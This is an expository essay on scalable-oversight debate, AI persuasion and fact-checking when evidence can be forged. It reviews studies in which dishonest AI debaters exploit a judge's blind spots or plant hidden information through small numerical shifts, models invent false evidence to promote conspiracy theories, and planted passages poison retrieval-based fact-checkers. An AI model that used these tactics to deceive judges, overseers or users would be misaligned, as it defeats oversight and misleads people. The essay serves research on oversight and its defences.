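In the reading experiments, software provided the guarantee by checking quotations against the story. Khan and colleagues' program ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required an exact match, so a quotation with a single wrong word was labelled "unverified". Both debaters saw the labels in later rounds and had instructions to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations.

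An exact match shows only that the words occur in the story. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had sold the ship," a debater could quote "the captain had sold the ship" and get the verified label. The judge would learn about the missing words only if the opponent quoted them.

Khan and colleagues measured what quotations contributed by having an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, decide debates in which debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did worst with arguments alone, because debaters assigned the wrong answer found it easier to lie. It did best with quotations alone, much better than with both. Consultancies showed the same pattern.

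The debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one, which is awkward for a method built on argument. An opponent can still help in a debate made of quotations, because each side can answer a misleading passage with a more complete one. But the wrong side can no longer explain passages away. Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept the arguments in their main experiment, because people find debates with arguments more natural to read.

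The study did not repeat the comparison with human judges, but they also seem to have relied on the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. The AI judges were less disciplined and sometimes accepted quotations labelled as unverified, despite instructions not to.

The method also requires a text that neither side wrote, because software would verify a quotation even if it came from a web page the liar had written.

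### A judge who can check a few facts

A small 2026 experiment suggests that letting a judge check a few facts, when software cannot check them all, can do more harm than good. For the experiment, an AI model invented three continents, each with about a page of politics and history, and wrote 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an AI model from Meta, read the description of a continent and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge had not read the description.

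Another copy of the model had the description and served as a fact-checker. The judge could ask it a limited number of times whether the description supported a particular assertion, and it was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter used two judges, one as large as the debaters and a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters.

| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, larger judge | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge |
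|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The figure for 20 questions comes from 39 debates, and each of the others comes from 318. None of the 39 ended in a dishonest win, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so the experiment does not show that 20 questions are better than none. The rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is harder to attribute to chance, since it means 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6 on the same debates.

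The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but incorrectly when allowed to ask them, and found two causes. One was that the fact-checker sometimes rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater when the judge asked about it. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that an authority had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it said no. This kind of mistake explained about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

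About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors had another cause. The judge asked about something the dishonest debater had said that was true but irrelevant, learned that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. Liars say many true things, so a confirmed detail supports their answer only if it would be less likely to be true if the answer were false. The genuine signatures on Ceglia's contract were this kind of true but irrelevant detail.

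The experimenter considers the fact-checker's mistakes more a design problem than a deep flaw in debate, and notes that the larger judge was already fairly resistant to irrelevant truths. But people also misread fact-checks and trust a speaker who gets an unimportant detail right. It is unclear whether the debaters were capable enough to argue well for a false answer.

The larger judge was right in 98% of debates before it could check anything, so checking was more likely to overturn a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one. The debaters also had little need to invent facts. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest side admitted that a rival country had lost toll revenue and only called the loss temporary. Two questions might help a judge much more against a debater who makes up treaties and battles. The experiment therefore shows a risk of careless checking but is only weak evidence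 about forgery.

### Misleading a judge with the truth

Real evidence can also mislead a judge when one side chooses which parts to show, as Michael and colleagues found in their consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the consultancies that their human judges got wrong. Asking for contrary evidence seldom helped, because an honest consultant who has none looks the same as a dishonest one who is hiding it.

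An opponent who knows the story can break this deadlock, but only by finding the right passage. Among the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater chose poor quotations in 67%, and the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26%.

The way debaters present their case can sway a judge even when the facts stay the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters not to fabricate and found that manipulative styles of argument moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

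Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a subtler effect, in which the judge reaches the right verdict but also receives information that a debater chose to plant. They analyse a form of debate in which one debater works through a long computation and states a probability at each step. The opponent can challenge any step, but the judge penalises only errors above a small tolerance. The first debater can therefore shift its figures slightly up or down without losing, and the pattern of shifts can carry information on a matter nobody asked about.

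Each shift may reveal very little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest looking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this channel but does not eliminate it. They also cite Hu and colleagues (2026), whose work illustrates how language models can manipulate beliefs through their use of evidence, without relying on directly false claims.

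Selective evidence is still less dangerous than forged evidence, because an opponent can answer a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence, which software will also verify. If someone forges the whole page, the opponent has no genuine next sentence to quote.

### How many documents a judge has time for

In Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, debate can go badly wrong even though neither debater can lie about the evidence. Each debater reveals N features of the world, and the judge forms the most reasonable belief given what both have revealed. Debate finds the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of them, but the result can be completely wrong if the answer depends on even one more.

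Some questions are unfair to the honest debater. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and each has an independent 50% chance of holding. The honest debater has time to prove five of them. The chance that the other five also hold is 1 in 32, so the judge gives a true claim a probability of about 3%, even if the dishonest debater only talks about something else.

A debater can also stall by raising a rare problem that looks serious until someone explains it. The honest side has to spend one or more turns explaining it, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the main case. A dishonest debater who can fabricate evidence can keep inventing such problems until the debate ends, rather than being limited to ones that exist.

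Kovařík and Carey also consider independent pieces of evidence. Each debater's best strategy is then to present its strongest pieces, and the judge multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose the true side has 20 genuine documents, each with a ratio of 3 in its favor, and the false side has only three, each with a ratio of 10 in its own favor. The table compares this case with one in which the false side can forge any number of documents, each of which a trusting judge would give a ratio of 10.

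| Documents each side may show | Odds if all documents are genuine | Odds if the false side can forge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 to 1 for the false answer | 37 to 1 for the false answer |
| 7 | 2.2 to 1 for the true answer | 4,600 to 1 for the false answer |
| 20 | 3.5 million to 1 for the true answer | 29 billion to 1 for the false answer |

The true side has far more evidence overall, but this helps only if the debate is long enough for each side to show at least seven documents. If the false side can forge documents, a longer debate makes things worse. A judge who suspected forgery would give each document less weight, as in the receipt calculation, and so would not become absurdly confident in the false answer. But to reach the true answer, the judge would also need some way to recognize the genuine documents.

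Kovařík and Carey think real debates can do better than their model because debaters can make broad claims and hold each other to them. In the example with ten conditions, the honest side can say that all ten hold and challenge the liar to name one that does not. The judge then has to check only that one. Irving and colleagues' game with a hidden picture of a cat works the same way. Alice says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

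This shortcut turns a ten-part dispute into a dispute about one record. A liar who can forge that record then has to forge only one document instead of ten.

In the model, if the verdict depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth. Designers can check for this warning sign without knowing the right answer. It appeared in the digit game without commitment.

### A judge with one blind spot

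In theory, debate can settle very large disputes because it ends in a small question that the judge answers correctly. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, and the judge can repeat the check, but a liar who knows of a mistake the judge always makes can use it to win every debate.

Suppose the prime-counting debate covers the numbers from 1 to 100, and the judge's only mistake is to believe that 91, which equals 7 × 13, is prime. There are 25 primes in this range, but Alice says 26. When Bob objects, she gives the true count of 15 for the lower half and a count of 11 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and they keep dividing it until only 91 is left. The judge then rules for Alice. The judge will be wrong in every debate of this kind, despite being right about the other 99 numbers, because Alice can always choose to lie about 91.

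If the rules let Bob explain himself, he could say that 91 is 7 times 13, and the judge could do the multiplication. Many blind spots disappear once someone points them out, but there may be no short explanation that exposes a good forgery.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. It proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy, since jurors with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues' own results suggest that diversity matters when jurors talk to each other. In panels of similar jurors, jurors in the minority who began with a correct answer abandoned it more often than those who began with a wrong answer corrected it, even though the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in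 diverse panels.

An AI judge can decide a debate wrongly even when it has the information it needs. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing side had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. One of the other 12 debates, all about general-knowledge questions, was impossible to decide without verified outside information. Today's models reason much better, which should reduce the logical errors, but they still could not decide a debate like that one without the verified information.

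Training makes the judge's blind spots more dangerous because it rewards debaters for finding them. Kenton and colleagues report encouraging results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), but write that debaters will still exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict what debaters can do. Verified quotes are one such restriction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists systematic human error as an open problem and suggests that debaters could block some questions from going to a person. This might stop a dishonest debater from exploiting a blind spot if the honest debater knows about it.

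### Two conflicting records and a third

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a technician serviced a boiler on March 3. Alice shows a page of the service log with an entry for that day. Bob shows a copy of the same page without the entry. The judge started at even odds and cannot tell which page is genuine.

Assume that the debater with the true answer always has the genuine page, and that the debater with the false answer manages to forge a convincing one with probability g. The judge can see two conflicting pages in two ways:

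- The technician serviced the boiler and Bob forged his page, which has probability g.
- The technician did not service it and Alice forged hers, which also has probability g.

If g is the chance that a liar can forge a page, the likelihood ratio when two pages conflict is g/g, or 1, so the judge stays at 50%. This is true even if forgery is rare, because one of the two pages must be forged. Rarity affects only how often such conflicts arise. When g is 0.1, nine debates in ten contain only the genuine page, and the judge is right 95% of the time overall. That falls to 75% when g is 0.5, and to 50% when every liar can forge a page.

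It would help the judge to know which debater is the better forger. If Alice could forge such a page 90% of the time and Bob only 30%, the conflict would be three times as likely when Alice was lying as when Bob was, and the judge should believe Bob with 75% confidence. But debate normally uses two copies of the same model, so the judge doesn't have this clue.

More argument may not help either. Alice can produce an invoice for the service, and Bob can produce an email cancelling it. Unless one of them makes a mistake, the judge will have four documents and still give each side a 50% chance of being right.

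When the judge cannot tell real evidence from invented, the best answer is that nobody can tell which side is right. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, but they recognize that debate becomes useless if debaters can always win by arguing that nothing is certain. Easy fabrication makes this problem worse. A liar who expects to lose can forge just enough evidence to make the records conflict, and can then avoid defeat because the honest answer is that nobody can tell.

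Suppose there is also a third record. A security firm logs every badge that opens the building's door, and neither debater can alter the log. The technician's badge has a 95% chance of appearing in it if the service took place and a 5% chance if it did not. If the badge appears, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the judge should be 95% confident that Alice is right. If it does not, the judge should be equally confident that Bob is right.

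The forged page is then almost useless, even though the judge still can't recognize it. When every liar could forge a page and no third record existed, a false answer won half the time, so training gave debaters no reason to be honest. With the door log, a false answer wins 5% of the time, so debaters who are free to choose their answers would learn to choose the true one, and might seldom need to open the log.

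This works only if the liar can't alter the third record. If a liar can alter the door log unnoticed one time in five, a judge who follows it is right 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. If the liar can do so half the time, the judge is right 47.5% of the time, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The record must also contradict the lie. After seeing the badge in the log, Bob could say that the technician came in only to collect some tools, which would fit the log just as well as Alice's story. He can't say this if he has already committed to saying that the technician was nowhere near the building. But a well-informed liar would know about the log and tell the story about the tools from the start. Alice would then need something more specific, such as an entry showing that the technician stayed for 90 minutes.

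Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many such checks a person needs when a single AI system makes a claim and no opponent challenges it. In their example, a conference organizer checks a schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen entries with fixed records of rooms and speakers. The organizer rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after enough successes. Choosing entries at random prevents the AI system from steering the organizer towards correct ones.

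Suppose a bad schedule breaks 5% of its requirements. If the organizer spots every broken requirement that comes up, 59 random checks will catch the schedule about 95% of the time. But the organizer may also mistake a satisfied requirement for a broken one. If that happens in 1% of checks on satisfied requirements, a perfect schedule will pass all 59 checks only about 55% of the time. More checking therefore rejects more false claims but also more true ones, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantees require known limits on both kinds of error.

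When records can be forged, there is no useful limit on how often a false claim passes. If the system that wrote the schedule could also write the room and speaker records, it could make them match the schedule everywhere. A bad schedule would then pass every check, however many the organizer made.

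## Do true claims persuade people better when the persuader may invent facts?

The conference organizer can compare a schedule with records that the AI system did not write. People who ask a chatbot about the moon landing often hear only its side, with nobody to point out what it has made up. Experiments on such conversations test whether true claims keep an advantage when there is no opponent.

True claims might persuade better for any of three reasons. People may recognize the truth, for example because it fits other things they know. The persuader may have more evidence to offer, which is the advantage in number. Or AI models may argue better for true claims because their developers trained them to be honest. A persuader who can invent evidence removes the second advantage, and someone can remove the third by training or instructing a model differently.

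### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met psychological needs and that facts would do little against them.

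Follow-up experiments suggested that the persuasive effect came mostly from the evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the procedure with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted through most changes to the conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, found that it also persisted when people thought they were talking to a human.

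These results fit the idea that true claims have more supporting evidence, because decades of investigation have produced much evidence against the best-known conspiracy theories. But the model only argued against the theories, so the experiments could not show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for them. The three researchers warned that the technology might also convince people to believe in conspiracies, as MIT Sloan reported at the time.

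### The same model on both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. A separate fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

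In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. In the third experiment, the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved. It also shows how many of the checkable claims the model made for the conspiracy were false, according to the fact-checking model.

| Model | May it invent? | Change when arguing for the conspiracy | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
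|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | Yes | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard | No | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was about as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Participants in the first two experiments rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them and said they contained more new information. Invented facts are bound to be new to the listener, but most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate even when it argued for a conspiracy theory.

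The averages do not show one difference that favours the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a conspiracy more often produced a small change, as if people had concluded that there might be some truth in it.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could be due to chance. So a false claim may convince many people who do not pass it on.

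### Why accuracy weakened the case for conspiracies

When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its arguments for conspiracy theories lost almost two thirds of their effect, while its arguments against them were about as effective as before. We would expect this if there are more true claims to make against a false theory than for it, and a persuader who may invent facts can cancel that advantage.

But a shortage of material explains only part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to argue accurately for a conspiracy theory, it did not really try, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which by a rough calculation account for about half of the drop. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to invent facts.

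Inaccurate claims may not explain all of the remaining loss either. In the second experiment, where GPT-4o was free to invent facts, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall pro-conspiracy average. People in those conversations may have chosen theories with more true facts in their favour. Requiring accuracy may also have made the model more hesitant, as well as limiting what it could claim. Either way, a persuader can raise belief in a false theory considerably with true but misleading statements.

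GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The truth had a large advantage with this model because OpenAI had built a model that usually would not argue the other side, but someone who wants to promote a conspiracy can use one of the other three.

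### More claims, and more false ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or any other strategy they tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

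Models also became less accurate when they made more claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

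The most persuasive combinations made more true claims as well as more false ones, so the false claims may not explain why they persuaded better. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6. Multiplying by the accuracy rates gives roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with 5 and 1. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

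This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where banning persuaders from inventing facts made a large difference. The results probably differ because plenty of true facts support either side of an issue like taxes or housing, so a persuader gains little by making up more, while most conspiracy theories have few true facts to support them. If so, invention helps most where the true side would otherwise have the largest advantage in the number of supporting facts.

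The number of claims also affects how much easier it is to supply true evidence than false. A human advocate needs time to find 25 facts, or some skill to make up 25 that sound right. A model does either within a conversation of about nine minutes. Skill is no longer scarce either, since the human competitors in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world debating champions. For a persuader with such a model, true evidence takes hardly less effort to supply than false evidence.

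### What the listener already knows

It is hard to say who ended up right about political opinions and conspiracy theories. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz with two possible answers to each question and paid people for correct answers. Some of the 1,242 participants took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

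People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in either direction. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy had less room to rise than to fall, which may explain why the models seem more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

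Two ways of allowing for this give different answers. One is to compare the shares of wrong and right answers that Claude changed. Without help, 29.8% of answers were wrong, and Claude corrected 12.2 points of those, or 41%. It spoiled 15.1 of the 70.2 points that would have been right, or 22%. By this measure, the truth was almost twice as persuasive. The other way is to allow for guessing. On a question with two options, people who guess are right half the time, so if all the wrong answers were guesses, another 29.8% of answers were lucky guesses and about 40% came from people who knew. If nobody who knew could be moved, Claude misled 51% of the lucky guessers and corrected 41% of the unlucky ones. This calculation is crude, because some questions were about illusions that make people confidently wrong, but it shows that the apparent advantage of truth could come entirely from people who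 already knew the answer and couldn't be misled.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this more directly. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and said how confident they were. An advisor then discussed five of the questions with them, arguing for the right or the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the advisor switched to its answer.

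| Situation | Advisor argues for the right answer | Advisor argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor, people unsure of their answer | 76% | 82% |
| AI advisor, people confident, first conversation | 84% | 57% |
| AI advisor, people confident, no feedback | 81% | 48% |
| Same, but the advisor only names an answer | 25% | 32% |
| AI advisor, people confident, last conversation | 78% | 63% |
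| Human advisor, people confident, last conversation | 65% | 33% |

Arguing for the true answer gave the advisor little advantage unless people were confident. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they estimated that the advantage was about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident and 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were confidently right and resisted a false answer. People who were confidently wrong were persuaded almost as easily as people who were unsure.

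This supports the first explanation in a limited form. People can notice when a false answer conflicts with something they know, even though they do not recognize truth as such. Their knowledge, like the door log in the boiler dispute, is a record that the persuader cannot alter. This is a form of the coherence advantage. It protects people least on subjects they know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask about.

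Right answers had an advantage only when the advisor had to explain itself. They had none in the row where the advisor only names an answer, so they were not simply more plausible. However, each advisor in that experiment argued either only for right answers or only for wrong ones, so some of the difference in the conversations may reflect trust that people built up along the way.

Human advisors gained more from arguing for the truth than AI advisors did, 32 points compared with 15. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that people find it harder to argue convincingly for something false, and that a persuader can get around this difficulty by using a model.

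### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisors conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Almost half of the concessions came on a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The advisor had to argue for day 5, but the correct answer is day 9. Leaving out the conversations with concessions reduced the average advantage of truth by about a fifth, and the remaining advantage could have been due to chance.

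This part of the advantage is unlikely to last. The concessions came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5, which replaced it in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped some of the hardest questions by then, but GPT-4.5 had conceded on the remaining questions too.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer, which they treated as that model's belief. The models then argued both for and against their beliefs before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when they defended what they believed, whether they argued against an opponent or alone.

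If models mostly believe true things, this would give true claims an advantage even against invented evidence. But another model compared the arguments without being told which side their author believed, and it rated those against the author's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence, so worse arguments do not explain why the models lost.

A simpler explanation is that the judge, also a model, already favored the same positions as the models arguing. It chose the same side of a question about 78% of the time when one model argued alone and about 85% of the time in debates, whichever models were arguing. Models trained on similar material probably tend to favor similar positions, which would make the judge easy to persuade. Human judges with opposing views might have reversed the result.

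Belief also made no overall difference to how often Jones and colleagues' human advisors succeeded. When they argued for a wrong answer, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it themselves and 26% if they had not. For right answers the pattern was reversed, and advisors succeeded 56% of the time if they had chosen the answer and 74% if they had not.

Even if believing a claim helps a model persuade others of it, this also helps a mistaken model spread its mistakes. Models do not always argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views opposed the models' own and let the models choose a side, the models often chose the judge's.

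### The days after an event

The advantage in number should be weakest just after something has happened, when little evidence exists for any account. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking at that point in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people who held conspiratorial views about a recent event, 472 in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

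In both cases, a conversation with a model reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. In the experiments described above, GPT-4o reduced belief in mostly older theories by 11 to 13 points, although those participants were unsure rather than believers. The difference is in the direction the advantage in number predicts.

With almost nothing known about the man who shot at Trump, the model also spent less of the conversation on facts and reasoning and more on arguing that people should wait until more was known. This worked better than showing people a list of the available facts. But the argument relies on the absence of evidence, so a forged message from the gunman would undo it. Nobody has tested how well a model could promote a new conspiracy theory when it can invent evidence and its opponents have almost none.

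### Corrections, time and looking things up

After each conversation in favour of a conspiracy, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had probably used false information, and a fresh model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth, participants who had heard the case against a conspiracy also received a correction, and their belief stayed low.

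Here the truth had a clear advantage, but the conditions were very good for correction. The correction reached everyone within minutes, and the correcting model had the full conversation, including the instructions that told the first model to deceive. A friend or fact-checker who tries to correct a chatbot's claims a month later has none of this. A general warning is easier to provide, and in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot intended to persuade them. But an honest persuader has the same intention, so this kind of warning does not favour the truth.

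Researchers don't know whether false beliefs from such conversations last as long as true ones, and they cannot ethically leave people deceived for two months to find out. Liu and colleagues did not follow up their quiz takers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, but they did not separate accurate from inaccurate conversations. The 2024 debunking effect lasted two months. After the Trump shooting, people who had talked to the debunking model were also less inclined to suspect a cover-up when a second gunman appeared two months later. The same approach after Kirk's death had no clear effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

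The quiz and the reasoning experiments also kept people from checking. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. Some of their participants learned the right answer after each conversation, which gives an idea of how checking could affect persuasion. On questions people were unsure about, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of those who had seen the right answers, compared with 95% for an advisor that had been right four times. Among those who had not seen the answers, the figures were 89% and 90%.

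Checking therefore helps people judge the persuader as well as the claim. The quiz takers seem to have done some checking from their own knowledge, since over ten questions they became less willing to follow Claude's wrong answers but no less willing to follow its right ones. People outside a laboratory can also search for information. On well-documented subjects, this should restore some of the advantage true claims have in the number of supporting facts, unless the persuader also wrote the pages people find.

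## Can planted documents change a fact-checker's verdict?

Most automated fact-checkers use a search step to select a few passages from a large collection of documents. A model then reads only those passages and gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A few forged passages are therefore enough to change the verdict if the search selects them, even when genuine documents outnumber them in the collection.

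### Five passages in a million

The search step usually turns the claim and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the passages by their similarity to the claim, without checking whether they are true or who wrote them.

Suppose someone claims a bridge passed its safety inspection last year, when it failed. The collection holds a million genuine passages, and 30 of them mention the bridge. Two report that it failed, and the other 28 give only background, such as the date of the inspection or the amount of traffic. A forger adds five passages saying the bridge passed. The forger wrote them to match the claim, so they rank first, followed by the two genuine reports and then the background.

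| Passages selected | Forged, "passed" | Genuine, "failed" | Genuine background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 23 |

The forged passages make up 0.0005% of the collection, but if the search selects five passages for the model to read, all five are forged. Selecting 30 cuts the forged share to 17%, but the added passages are mostly background, and five of the seven passages that give a result are still forged.

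Another million genuine passages about other subjects would not change these numbers. Having more genuine passages than forgeries protects a verdict only if many of the genuine ones answer the question being checked, as they do for the moon landing. Random picks helped Bob catch forgeries in the debate about scientific papers, but a search step doesn't pick at random. Ten random passages from this collection would include a forgery about once in 20,000 tries, but they would hardly ever mention the bridge.

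Five forgeries by one person should count as one source, but a system given only the text has no direct way to check who wrote them.

### Classifiers that learned from planted evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured how much of the selected evidence can come from a small amount of planted text. They used two public sets of claims with evidence from web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims and three verdicts. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims and six verdicts, from "pants on fire" to "true".

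For each training claim, a small Google language model wrote five sentences that pointed to a wrong verdict. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers. The sentences written against it cited company statements, a report by a labour organisation and internal audits.

Planted sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW. They made up as much as 35.2% of the selected passages, almost five times their 7.4% share of the collection. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148.

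Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the training evidence and tested the classifier on clean evidence. The training data paired correct verdicts with evidence that contradicted them, so the classifier presumably learned to misread genuine evidence. These results therefore do not show that a forgery can change the verdict on the claim it is about.

The two largest figures come from single runs. Qazi and colleagues also averaged five runs, and the loss was similar on LIAR-RAW but much smaller on RAWFC. The table shows average F1 scores for two search models.

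| Claims | Search model | Clean evidence | Planted sentences | Planted sentences, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC | Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW | Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW | Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 |

The classifier's clean scores on LIAR-RAW were already low. Guessing among six equally common verdicts would score about 0.17, so the classifier went from somewhat better than guessing to no better than guessing. On RAWFC, where it had worked reasonably well, it lost only about 7% of its score.

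The filter in the last column uses the advantage in coherence. It takes the 20 passages closest to the claim, compares each with the other 19 in meaning and vocabulary, and discards the ten that fit least. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding ten passages at random would remove half. It recovered 73% to 80% of the lost score on LIAR-RAW and at least 72% on RAWFC. It made no measurable difference on clean collections, so an operator could leave it on all the time.

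Fitting in with other passages is a sign of truth only if most of those passages are genuine. If the forger in the bridge example planted 15 passages instead of five, the two genuine reports would stand out. Qazi and colleagues also tested the filter only on forgeries written without knowledge of it, which they call the easier setting. A filter can do much worse on harder forgeries. The developers of an earlier filter reported 94% accuracy in detecting cruder forgeries, but it caught only 27% to 38% of these fluent ones.

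### Forgeries next to genuine evidence

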